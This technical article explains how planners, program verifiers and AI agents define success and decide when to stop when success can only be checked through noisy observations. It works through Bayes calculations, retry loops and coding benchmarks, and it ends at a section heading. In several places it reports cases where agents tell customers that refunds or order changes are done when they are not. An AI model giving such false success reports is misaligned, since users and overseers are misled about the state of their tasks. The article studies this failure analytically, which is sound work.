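# Goal satisfaction and halting when success can only be checked through noisy observations

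## How planners and program verifiers define success and stopping

An automated agent's task can be finished in the sense that the world has reached the state somebody wanted, or in the sense that the agent has stopped working, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a customer-service agent is told to refund $80 for a returned pair of shoes. It sends a request to the shop's payment system, receives the reply "status: ok", tells the customer that the money is on its way and closes the ticket. The agent had a sensible reason to stop, but the payment ledger contains no refund. Perhaps "ok" meant only that the payment system had received the request, and some later step dropped it.

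The shoe example is invented, but real agents fail in the same way. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told its customer about a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Advani found such claims in nearly half of the failed runs in simulated airline and retail service. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a retail failure that is harder to spot. The agent had to change all of a customer's pending t-shirt orders to purple, size S. Twelve of its thirteen calls to the shop's software were correct, it reported the changes as complete, and the simulated customer left satisfied, but one pending order had not been changed.

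An agent that can see the ledger only through replies of this kind needs a definition of success and a rule for when it may stop. Two older fields, automated planning and program verification, have exact versions of both for an easier situation. In automated planning, a program finds a sequence of actions that will bring about a desired state. In program verification, people prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Both fields start from a goal condition G, a statement that the plan or program has to make true about the actual state of the world or the machine. For the refund, G is "the ledger contains an $80 refund to this customer". An agent or program halts when it stops working on the task, whether or not G holds. If the agent says the task is done when G does not hold, it has made a false success report.

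### Plans that lead to the goal

A classical planning problem consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal condition. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, the facts it changes. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, worked out this form for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved around rooms and pushed boxes. Their program represented the world as a list of logical statements. Each action had an "add list" of statements that became true and a "delete list" of statements that the program could no longer count on. All other statements stayed the same. STRIPS treated a goal, such as some box being at place b, as satisfied once a theorem prover could derive it from the current list.

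Later planners share a standard notation for such problems, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998. Fox and Long (2011) explain in *PDDL2.1* that PDDL keeps the actions in one description and the objects, initial state and goal in another, so that many problems can share one set of actions. In one of their examples, the goal is that the truck is in Paris and the car is in Rome. The problem description does not include how to find out where the truck is.

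Let γ(s, a) be the state that results from performing action a in state s; it is undefined if the preconditions of a do not hold in s. A plan is a finite list of actions, π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. Starting from the initial state s₀, the actions produce s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), and so on up to sₙ. The plan is correct, and is called a solution, if every step is defined and the goal G holds in sₙ.

*Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024, pre-publication version) uses robots in a container port as its running example. In a simplified version, one robot is at dock 1, holding nothing, and container c is on top of pile 1 at the same dock. Dock 2 is adjacent and free, and it has pile 2. The goal G is "c is on pile 2", and three actions are enough to reach it.

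| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take c from pile 1 | Robot at dock 1; grip empty; c on top of pile 1 | Robot holds c; c no longer on pile 1 |
| Move to dock 2 | Docks adjacent; robot at dock 1; dock 2 free | Robot at dock 2 |
| Put c on pile 2 | Robot at dock 2; robot holds c | c on pile 2; grip empty |

The initial state meets the preconditions for taking c. Taking c leaves the robot at dock 1, so it can move to dock 2. It arrives holding c, so it can put c down, and the effect of that last action is G. These steps fully prove that the plan is correct before the robot executes any of it.

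Executing a plan is different from planning. Nilsson and Fikes warned readers to distinguish applying an operator, which changes the program's model of the world, from running the associated routine, which moves the robot. Ghallab and colleagues give a small execution procedure called Run-Plan. It observes the current state and returns "success" if the list of actions is empty. If actions remain, it takes the next one off the list and returns "failure" if that action's preconditions do not hold. Otherwise it performs the action and starts again.

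Halting with "success" therefore means only that no actions remain in the list. Suppose the robot's grip fails at the first step. It still drives to dock 2, because the preconditions for moving do not mention cargo. There Run-Plan finds that the robot holds nothing and returns failure. If instead the first two steps succeed but the container slides off pile 2 at the third, Run-Plan returns success, because no remaining action has a precondition that could reveal the accident. Ghallab and colleagues offer an optional line that compares the observed state with the goal just before Run-Plan would return success. With that line, Run-Plan detects that the container has fallen, provided that the observation is correct.

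Classical planners can do without the extra line because they assume that the world changes only when the agent acts, that each action has exactly one outcome, which the agent can predict, and that the agent always knows the current state. They also ignore time, beyond the order of the steps. An agent that knows its starting state and remembers its actions can then calculate its current state without observing it. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few if any real environments satisfy all of these assumptions. In their example, a classical "open door" action makes the door open, while a physical robot has to find the knob, grasp it, turn it and pull, monitoring as it goes.

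### Actions with several possible outcomes

The first assumption to give up is that each action has one outcome. Let γ(s, a) now be a set of possible next states, and let a plan be a rule that assigns an action to each state the agent may find itself in. "The plan reaches the goal" then becomes ambiguous, because one plan can have many possible runs. Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, separated three meanings:

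- A weak plan has at least one possible run that reaches G.
- A strong plan reaches G on every possible run, however the actions turn out.
- A strong cyclic plan may repeat itself, but from every state into which it can lead, it still has some way of reaching G.

If the port robot's grip sometimes slips and leaves the container on pile 1, the three-action sequence becomes only a weak plan, which works if the grip happens to hold. Trying to take c until the robot holds it, then moving and putting it down, is a strong cyclic plan. A strong plan would need a different action, such as lifting c with a crane that never slips.

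Strong plans never visit the same state twice, so the number of steps has a fixed upper limit. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, point out that many everyday tasks have no such solution. Hitting a coconut may leave it unchanged, and a house of cards may collapse, putting the builder further from the goal. In both cases the sensible plan is to keep trying, and nobody can say in advance how many tries it will take. Traverso (1999), in *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited*, gives the example of a robot that tries to pick up a block until it succeeds.

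*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) distinguishes strong plans from strong cyclic plans in fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning. A strong plan has to reach the goal even if an adversary picks every outcome, whereas a strong cyclic plan has to reach it only if the outcomes are fair. Fairness means roughly that an outcome that stays possible eventually occurs.

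If the grip holds with probability 0.8 on each independent attempt, the chance of n slips in a row is 0.2ⁿ, or about one in ten million for ten attempts. Retrying until the grip holds therefore terminates with probability one, meaning that endless runs may be possible but together have probability zero. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) notes the correspondence between strong cyclic plans and plans that reach the goal with probability one. A grip that jammed after its first failure would break this guarantee, because no later attempt could succeed.

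When a plan repeats an action until it succeeds, the plan has to include observation. The robot with the predictable grip could have worked without sensing anything, but the robot that tries until it holds the container has to check after each attempt and use the result to decide whether to stop.

### Loops that repeat until a condition fails

Programs have had this structure from the start. The standard construct is the while loop, "while B do S": the computer tests condition B, executes the instructions S if B is true, tests B again, and leaves the loop the first time B is false. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for what such a program achieves, and a set of rules for proving it. The notation, now known as the Hoare triple, is

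{P} S {Q}

where S is a program, P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. If P is true when S starts, Q is true when S completes. The postcondition plays the part of G.

The words "when S completes" can be read in two ways. Partial correctness requires the stated final condition to hold if the program halts, while total correctness also requires the program to halt. A loop that runs forever is partially correct with respect to every postcondition, because it never reaches a final state that could violate one. Likewise, a refund agent that never closes a ticket satisfies any partial correctness requirement on how tickets are closed.

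To prove a loop partially correct, a programmer needs a loop invariant, an assertion P that is true before the loop begins and that each pass through the loop preserves. If the loop exits, P is still true and the loop condition B is false. In symbols, from {P and B} S {P} one may conclude {P} while B do S {P and not B}. The programmer then shows that "P and not B" implies the goal G.

Termination needs a separate argument, and Hoare stated that his rules gave no basis for one. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces such arguments, which predate Hoare's rules, to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that the programmer name a quantity "asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops". *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) generalized the argument using well-ordered sets, in which no sequence can decrease forever. The decreasing quantity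 is called a ranking function. For most loops, a whole number that decreases on every pass and never drops below zero is enough.

Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. All variables are whole numbers, none of them negative:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)

The goal condition is that q is the quotient and r the remainder, so x = r + y·q and r < y. With x = 17 and y = 5, the pair (r, q) goes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). The loop then ends because 5 ≤ 2 is false, and 17 = 2 + 5·3. For the general case, Apt and Olderog's four-step proof of total correctness assumes y > 0 and uses the invariant "r ≥ 0, y > 0 and x = r + y·q".

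1. The invariant holds at the start. There r is x and q is 0, so r + y·q = x.
2. Each pass preserves it. The loop body runs only if y ≤ r, so the new remainder r − y is not negative. The new sum is (r − y) + y·(q + 1) = r + y·q, which was x before the pass and is x after it.
3. At the exit, "y ≤ r" is false, so r < y. Together with the invariant, this is G.
4. The ranking function is r. It falls by y, which is at least 1, on every pass, and by the invariant it never drops below zero. The loop must end, after at most x passes.

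The fourth step requires the assumption y > 0. If y = 0, subtracting y leaves r unchanged, so the condition 0 ≤ r is always true and the loop runs forever. Hoare proved the program partially correct with no precondition, and his proof covers y = 0 because a run that never ends cannot produce a wrong answer.

A program can meet its exit condition without reaching its goal. *Cyclic Proofs in Hoare Logic and its Reverse* (2025) gives an even smaller program, which subtracts 2 from x while x > 0 and should finish with x = 0. If x starts at 5, it passes through 3 and 1 to −1, where the loop stops because −1 is not greater than 0. The loop has halted normally, but G is false. Inferring "x is 0" from "x > 0 is false" requires the invariant "x is even and not negative", which in turn requires an even starting value.

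Turing showed that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt, even if every test inside the program works perfectly. The refund agent poses a different problem, because we know that it halted but not whether G was true when it did.

### The assumption about the final test

Planners and program verifiers assume that the test for being finished reads the true state, an assumption the refund agent cannot make. When the division program evaluates "y ≤ r", it compares y with the actual value of r, the same r that appears in the invariant and in the goal condition. Step 3 of the proof moves from "the test came out false" to "r < y" without justification because in Hoare's setting the two are the same fact. Hoare acknowledged that physical faults were still possible. He wrote that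 once somebody has proved the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct, confidence in the results is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

He also assumed that evaluating a condition has no side effects. Testing y ≤ r, for example, changes neither y nor r. An agent that checks on a refund by sending the request again cannot make this assumption, because its check may issue a second refund.

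The corresponding assumption in planning is called full observability, and planners can keep it even when actions have several possible outcomes. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* states in a footnote that it assumes no uncertainty about the current state of the system. Under this assumption, a robot that tries until it holds the container always knows the result of its last attempt, even if it can't predict the next one. When planners drop full observability, the goal can hold without the agent being able to tell. Rintanen's *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* gives a three-state example in which the agent repeatedly passes through the goal state but never learns when it is there. Some planners therefore accept only plans that end with the agent knowing that the goal holds.

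### Success signals and their two error rates

An agent without direct access to the state must replace the perfect test with a success signal, an observation that it takes to mean that G holds. The signal might be a sensor reading, a test result or a tool's output. For the refund agent, it is "status: ok". Two probabilities describe how reliable the signal is.

- The true-pass rate t is the probability that the check reports success when G holds.
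- The false-pass rate f is the probability that the check reports success when G does not hold.

Let t be the probability that an observation reports success when the goal holds, and f the probability that it reports success when the goal does not hold. These two probabilities need not add up to 1 or any other fixed number. A payment system that replies "ok" to every request has t = 1 and f = 1, so its replies carry no information about whether a payment succeeded. Hoare's loop test and the planner's fully observed goal have t = 1 and f = 0.

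Since the signal can now differ from the truth, the agent's decision to halt or continue can go wrong in two ways.

| | G is true | G is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent halts** | Correct finish: the refund is in the ledger and the ticket is closed | Premature halt: the ticket is closed and the customer has no money |
| **Agent continues** | Overrun: the refund exists and the agent keeps working, perhaps issuing another | Correct continuation: the refund is missing and the agent is still trying |

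Agents can overrun a goal as well as halt too early, although most discussion of unreliable agents concerns premature halts. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that turns on a lamp as instructed but keeps navigating through the house because it has not recognized that the lamp is on. The paper's test, VIGIL, places agents in simulated homes with only a camera view and requires a final report. It scores the state of the world separately from the report, which distinguishes an agent that never lit the lamp from one that lit it and kept going. The paper's four outcomes roughly match the four cells: verified success, unsupported commitment (the agent reports success without sufficient evidence), post-attainment drift (the agent reaches the goal but does not stop), and missed execution. Missed execution differs from the bottom right cell because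 continuing while G is false is the right decision in the middle of a task, and becomes a failure only if the agent runs out of steps before reaching the goal.

Which mistake is worse depends on the task. A premature halt on the refund leaves an angry customer who may write in again, while in an overrun the agent may pay the refund twice. If an agent halts exactly when it receives the success signal, its rate of premature halts depends on f and its rate of overruns depends on 1 − t.

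The two rates do not yet tell the agent how likely it is that G holds, given the signal it has received. That probability is the agent's belief in G, and it depends also on how likely G was beforehand. Let p be the agent's belief before the reply arrives. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the belief afterwards:

P(G | success signal) = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

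The numerator is the probability that G holds and the signal appears. The denominator adds the probability that G does not hold and the signal appears.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70 percent of refund requests end up in the ledger, that the payment system replies "ok" to 95 percent of those, and that it also replies "ok" to 20 percent of the requests that it later drops. Then p = 0.7, t = 0.95 and f = 0.2, and

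P(G | "ok") = 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.06) ≈ 0.917.

Out of 1,000 requests, 700 lead to a refund and 300 do not. The agent sees "ok" on 665 of the 700 and 60 of the 300, or 725 in all. If it closes every ticket with an "ok", about one in twelve of the tickets it closes (60 of 725) will have no refund. It will also keep working on 35 tickets whose refunds have already gone through.

The same "ok" leaves a lower probability of completion in a shop where fewer requests end up in the ledger. If only 30 percent did and the two rates stayed the same, the belief after an "ok" would be about 0.67, and a third of the closed tickets would be wrong. To judge whether it is safe to stop, an agent therefore needs a realistic estimate of how often its own actions work, as well as of how good its check is. If its figures for p, t or f are wrong, the formula will give a precise but wrong number.

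With t = 1 and f = 0, the formula reduces to the classical test. One success signal raises any nonzero belief to 1, and its absence lowers any belief less than 1 to 0. If f is greater than zero, however small, an agent that was not already certain of G is still not certain after the signal.

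## What a correctness proof shows when the loop condition is a noisy reading

The refund agent's routine is a short loop. It sends the request, checks the status, and repeats both steps until the status is "ok". If a variable called "reading" stores the latest result of the check, the program is

reading := fail; while reading ≠ pass do (act; reading := check)

To evaluate this loop condition, the computer compares the stored reading with "pass", and it never gets the comparison wrong. The noise enters one step earlier, when the check stores the reading.

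### What Hoare's rule proves about this loop

Hoare's rule for loops applies here unchanged. When a while loop exits, its condition is false, so reading = pass. This follows without an invariant, but it concerns the agent's memory and does not by itself establish G, which concerns the ledger.

To prove G from reading = pass, the programmer needs an invariant, and the natural candidate is "if reading = pass, then G holds". It is true before the loop starts because the reading is then "fail", and at the exit, where reading = pass, it implies G. The difficult step is showing that each round preserves it. The invariant holds trivially if the check returns "fail", but if the check returns "pass", it holds only if G does. The proof therefore works if the programmer adds the premise that a pass implies G, which means f = 0.

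If f is above zero, the premise is false, and so is the triple the programmer wanted to prove, because some possible run halts with G false. Hoare's notation cannot express the error rate. A triple holds only if every run that halts does so with G true, so it fails whether the check wrongly passes one bad result in a million or half of them.

*Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, by Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, presents a planning language with sensing actions and while loops. The language builds in the premise that an agent's knowledge may be incomplete but is always correct. In one example, a robot has to change a halogen bulb and will burn out if the lamp is on, so it checks the switch first. The language cannot describe a check that reports "off" when the lamp is on.

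### Why a ranking function on the world no longer proves that the loop ends

Suppose the port robot has five containers to move and moves one each round. The number of containers left is a ranking function, so a classical loop that runs while containers remain ends after five rounds.

If the robot stops when a camera reports that the pile is empty, the ranking function still limits how long G can stay false, but the loop's length depends on the readings. The ranking function reaches zero after five rounds, but the loop continues if the camera reports a container that isn't there. If t = 0.95 and the camera's errors are independent, the robot makes at least one unnecessary round in one run out of 20 and at least two in one run out of 400, and no fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough. If the camera never reports an empty pile, for example because its lens is covered, the loop runs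 forever after the work is done. A false pass may also stop the robot after the second round, with three containers left.

### How often the loop exits, and how often it is right

The simplest case to calculate is one in which every round is a fresh attempt. A coding agent, for instance, might write a new program from scratch each time and run the same tests on it. Let p be the probability that an attempt makes G true. A round then ends the loop in one of two ways. The attempt works and passes, with probability pt, or it does not work and passes anyway, with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that the loop exits in a given round is the sum,

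q = pt + (1 − p)f.

The loop exits in exactly round n if it fails to exit n − 1 times and then exits, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹q. The mean of that distribution is 1/q rounds. The probability that it exits in round n with G true is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹pt, and adding this up over all n gives

P(G at exit) = pt/q.

This is the Bayes formula for a single success signal again, with p as the prior belief. The ratio is the same in every round, so a pass in the hundredth round is as trustworthy as a pass in the first. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives both results for language models that redraw an answer until a scoring program accepts one.

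| p | t | f | Exit chance per round, q | Mean rounds, 1/q | P(G at exit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 10.5 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 20.6 | 98% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 0% |

The second row describes a check that is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not G holds, and attempts that work one time in twenty. Out of 400 attempts, 20 work, and 19 of those pass the check. The other 380 do not work, but 19 of those also pass, so half of all exits are wrong.

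In the last row the task is impossible, yet the loop still ends after 20 rounds on average, and about 95 percent of runs end within 60. If the agent reports what it has read, every run that ends produces a false report of success. With a perfect check the loop would run forever, so the failure would at least be visible.

The refund agent differs from the coding agent in that a refund, once in the ledger, stays there while the agent keeps trying. The probability of G at exit is therefore p/(p + (1 − p)f), or 51 percent with the numbers of the second row. The formula doesn't include the true-pass rate, because when the check misses a real refund, the refund remains in the ledger and the agent tries again, at the risk of paying twice.

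### Proof methods for programs with random outcomes

Computer scientists have extended Hoare's approach to programs that make random choices, and the extensions give formal proofs of these results. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2017) begins with a small example. A variable x starts at 1, and while x is not 0, the program flips a fair coin and moves x one step up or down around the cycle 0, 1, 2. The program terminates with probability one, but the classical rule cannot prove this because no quantity decreases on both outcomes of the coin.

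An older rule, published by McIver and Morgan in 2005, handles this case. It requires a whole-number quantity that stays between two fixed limits and has at least a fixed positive probability of decreasing in every round. For the noisy loop, the quantity can be 1 while the reading is "fail" and 0 once it is "pass". It decreases with probability q, so the loop terminates with probability one if q is greater than zero. The ranking quantity in this proof depends on the reading, whereas the one in the classical proof depended on the world, and this proof works equally well for the impossible task.

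Another tool is the ranking supermartingale, a number assigned to each program state that falls by some fixed amount per step on average, though it may rise on some steps. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan used it in 2013 to prove termination with probability one, and *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement* (2024) compares its role to that of the ranking function in Hoare's logic. For the noisy loop, the number can be 1/q while the loop is running and 0 after a pass. After one more round, its average value is (1 − q) × 1/q = 1/q − 1. It falls by one per round on average, so the loop takes at most 1/q rounds on average.

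A loop can terminate with probability one and still have an infinite average running time. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, give the example of a random walk that steps left or right with equal probability until it reaches zero. A noisy loop can behave similarly if q shrinks over time, perhaps because a payment system becomes less responsive to repeated requests. If the chance of exit in round n is 1/(n + 1), the loop is still running after N rounds with probability 1/(N + 1). That probability tends to zero, but so slowly that the mean number of rounds is infinite. If the chance of exit is instead 1/(n + 1)², half of all runs never end.

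Ranking supermartingales cannot prove every case of termination with probability one. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana therefore use two functions, one that does not increase on average and one that measures the distance to termination. They showed that their rules suffice for every program in their class that terminates with probability one, as long as one can prove the necessary arithmetic facts. This settled a question that had been open for 40 years. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) builds on rules of this kind to prove properties beyond termination, such as conditions on what an endless process does infinitely often.

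To reason about G, the programmer replaces the true-or-false postcondition with a number whose expected value at the end of the program can be calculated. Let [G] be 1 in states where G holds and 0 elsewhere. If runs that never end count as zero, the expected value of [G] at the end is the probability that the program halts with G true. A Hoare triple then becomes a statement such as "from any state satisfying P, the program has a probability of at least 0.9 of halting with G true".

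Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2018), in *How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?*, proved a rule for loops whose rounds are independent and identical. The rule divides the expected value of a quantity after one round, counted only if the loop exits, by the probability of exit. For [G], these two numbers are pt and q, so the rule gives pt/q. A companion rule gives the expected running time. Batz and colleagues wanted these rules for rejection sampling, which draws random cases until one matches the observed data and so has the same structure as the noisy loop. For some networks of real-world variables, the expected time to get one matching case was more than 10¹⁸ steps, so a guarantee of termination with probability one can be of little practical use.

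All of these proofs take p, t and f as inputs, and the check has to appear in the program text as a random step with stated probabilities. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) extends the expected-value method to programs that track their own beliefs about a partially observed world, and it also requires the programmer to model the observations explicitly. The programmer replaces the false premise that a pass implies G with a premise about how often a pass is wrong. This is an improvement because people can measure error rates. However, if the value of f is wrong, the number the proof derives will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

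### Software tests as noisy checks

Software engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct, and the test oracle problem is that most software has no complete oracle. Instead, a programmer writes down a few inputs and their expected outputs, and the program passes if it produces those outputs.

In the coding exercise HumanEval/30, the task is to return only the positive numbers from a list. One model wrote a function that selected the right numbers but also converted each to a whole number, so that 2.5 would become 2. The function passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this and similar cases by running many more tests on programs that had passed the original ones. They estimated that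 HumanEval's original tests accept 25 percent of the wrong programs that Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, writes for these exercises. This measured value of f is five times the 0.05 in the examples above.

An ordinary test gives the same result every time it runs on the same program, so if it misses the conversion error once, it will always miss it. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code, usually because the result depends on timing, a network connection or the order in which other tests have run. It can fail on a correct program, which lowers t, and pass on a broken one, which raises f.

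Engineers often deal with a flaky failure by running the test again. If the code is broken and the test passes by accident in 5 percent of runs, an engineer who reruns it until it passes is executing the noisy loop with p = 0, because only the reading changes between rounds. Other rules for repeating a check can make better use of the extra readings than stopping at the first pass.

Even the larger test sets that researchers treat as ground truth are imperfect measures of success. Stroebl and colleagues had to drop 28 exercises from one benchmark because the extended tests rejected every solution, from every model, that had passed the original tests. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on very large numbers.

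### A batch of easy and impossible tasks

The exit formula uses a single value of p, but an agent's tasks usually vary in difficulty. For example, an agent might have 1,000 tasks and a check that accepts every correct result and one in twenty wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 0.05. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 on half of the tasks, and the other half are impossible. The agent retries each task until the check accepts a result.

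In the first round, 250 of the possible tasks pass with a correct result and 12.5, on average, pass with a wrong one. Another 25 passes come from the impossible tasks, so 87 percent of the 287.5 passes are correct. Tasks leave the batch when they pass. In every round, more than half of the remaining possible tasks leave but only 5 percent of the impossible ones do, so the impossible tasks make up a growing share of the batch.

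| Round | Passes in this round | Correct among them | Correct among all passes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 287.5 | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 148.4 | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | 33.7 | 38% | 77% |
| 10 | 16.1 | 2% | 68% |
| Every task has stopped | – | – | 48% |

The agent and the check do not get worse over the rounds, and for any single task a late pass is as trustworthy as an early one. But someone who does not know which tasks are impossible should trust a pass in round 10 far less than one in round 1, because repeated failures are evidence that the task cannot be done. The final figure of 48 percent combines the possible tasks, where 95 percent of the results are correct, with the impossible ones, where none are.

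### Experiments with code and mathematics

Interest in such loops grew when *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a model could gain from repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9 percent in a single attempt and 56 percent in at least one of 250 attempts. These figures count a fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Without such tests, correct attempts were hard to pick out. On a set of mathematics problems, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the best automatic method for choosing an answer improved only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

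Stroebl and colleagues then studied what happens when the tests are unreliable. They used two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, each with an original version and an extended version that has many more tests. They used the original tests as the check and the extended tests as a proxy for the truth. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model for HumanEval, and 50 for MBPP.

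The limit they found is the pt/q of the exit formula, which is the share of correct programs among those that pass. An agent that retries until the tests pass cannot exceed this limit, however much computing power it has. For several of the weaker models, the limit was below the first-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, so they could not match it by retrying. Current models are much better at exercises like these, so these comparisons are dated, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model whose check has a false-pass rate above zero.

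They also penalized wrong results. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost between zero and eight points, and giving up scored zero. They varied the maximum number of attempts up to 200 and averaged over 1,000 random orderings. When a wrong program lost four points, the best maximum was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best maximum was zero attempts.

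The cause was the mixture of easy and hard exercises. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues modelled 58 percent of the HumanEval exercises as easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest as hard, with p = 0.13. With these values, t = 1 and f = 0.25, the exit formula gives 84 percent correct among first-round passes, but only 72 percent among all results once every exercise has stopped. In the experiments, the share of wrong programs among those that passed rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

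Later work has confirmed the ceiling and qualified it in two ways. One is that when a check gives a score instead of a verdict, the agent can raise the score it requires, which lowers both t and f and makes the loop run longer. Dorner and colleagues showed that the accuracy then depends on the ratio t/f at the strictest settings. If p = 0.05 and the ratio levels off at 19, its value when t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the accuracy cannot exceed 50 percent however strict the agent becomes. If the ratio rises to 1,000, the limit is 98 percent, and if some setting accepts correct answers and no wrong ones, the limit disappears. They also proved that short runs cannot be used to tell which of these cases applies. In their experiments, two scoring models gave nearly the same accuracy when the agent drew few answers but very different accuracy when it drew many.

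The other qualification is that f depends on the model whose work is being checked as well as on the check. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, passed the original tests, compared with 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. The pattern also appears in natural-language reasoning, where *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that a weak and a strong model acting as checkers both rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers from the strongest model in the study.

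Iyengar presents the HumanEval result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who had reported more false positives from weaker models. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose that GPT-4o is right in 90 percent of its attempts and Vicuna-7B in 10 percent, and that all correct programs pass. In 1,000 attempts, GPT-4o produces 900 correct programs and 100 wrong ones. 31 of the wrong programs pass, so about 3 percent of its passes are wrong. Vicuna-7B produces 100 correct programs and 900 wrong ones. Only 13 or 14 of the wrong programs pass, but they make up 12 percent of its passes. The stronger model is still the safer choice, though by less than its accuracy suggests, and a team that changes its model has to measure f again.

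Iyengar found that recalibration removes the effect for checks that give a score. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models than from the smaller. After he adjusted the threshold so that 90 percent of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of 19 did, which is what chance would produce. The same adjustment can't be made to a set of pass-or-fail tests, because it has no threshold.

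A low true-pass rate matters most when the agent cannot retry. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent with one attempt per bug fixed 32.5 percent of the bugs in another SWE-bench test set. The figure fell to 25.1 percent when a language model discarded the fixes it rated below 0.5, because some of those fixes were correct.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the mixed-batch effect directly. They had a model attempt mathematics problems repeatedly, grouped the problems by how many attempts it took for an automatic verifier to accept a solution, and asked human experts to re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28 percent of them wrong when two attempts had been enough, 35 percent when it took three or four, and 49 percent when it took five to eight. Two language models given the same task also found more errors after more attempts, but the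 error rates they reported were only about a quarter to a half of the experts'.

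## Reaching a goal and recognizing that it has been reached

The classical proof still works for a noisy loop if the check never passes a failure (f = 0). In the 1980s, robotics researchers worked out when a robot with inaccurate sensors can have such a check. They assumed that every error stays below a known limit and planned motions that end where the sensor readings show for certain that the robot has reached the goal.

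### A peg, a hole and a rule for stopping

In *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots*, Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor (1984) proposed a formal method for deriving a strategy from the shapes of the parts and explicit estimates of the errors in sensing and control. Their standard problem was to insert a peg into a hole only slightly wider than the peg. The robot moves in a general direction and slides along whatever it touches, so that contact guides the peg and the robot doesn't have to steer to exact coordinates.

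Latombe, Lazanas and Shekhar (1989), in *Robot Motion Planning with Uncertainty in Control and Sensing*, set out a two-dimensional version. They shrink the peg to a point and narrow the hole by the width of the peg, which leaves the geometry of the task unchanged. The goal G is the bottom edge of the narrowed hole. The model has three error limits:

- The robot's direction of motion differs from the commanded direction by less than a fixed angle.
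- The position reading is less than a distance ρ from the true position.
- The force sensor detects contact and measures the direction in which the surface pushes back, with an error of less than an angle ε.

The model contains no probabilities. A plan has to work for every combination of errors within the limits, just as a strong plan has to work for every outcome of its actions.

Each motion command consists of a direction and a termination predicate, a test on the sensor readings and the elapsed time that stops the motion as soon as it is true. For the peg, the predicate has two conditions: the measured position is within ρ of the bottom edge, and the measured force points straight up to within ε. The force shows that the peg is resting on a horizontal surface, which could be the bottom of the hole or the surface beside it. The position reading distinguishes the two if the hole is deeper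 than 2ρ. If ρ is 1 mm and the hole is 3 mm deep, a peg beside the hole always gives a reading more than 2 mm above the bottom, so the predicate stays false. If the hole is only 1.5 mm deep, the reading could be as little as 0.5 mm above the bottom, and the robot might stop with the peg still outside.

A preimage of a goal G for a motion command is a set of starting positions from which the robot is guaranteed to reach G and to be in G when the termination predicate stops it.

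### Planning backwards from the goal

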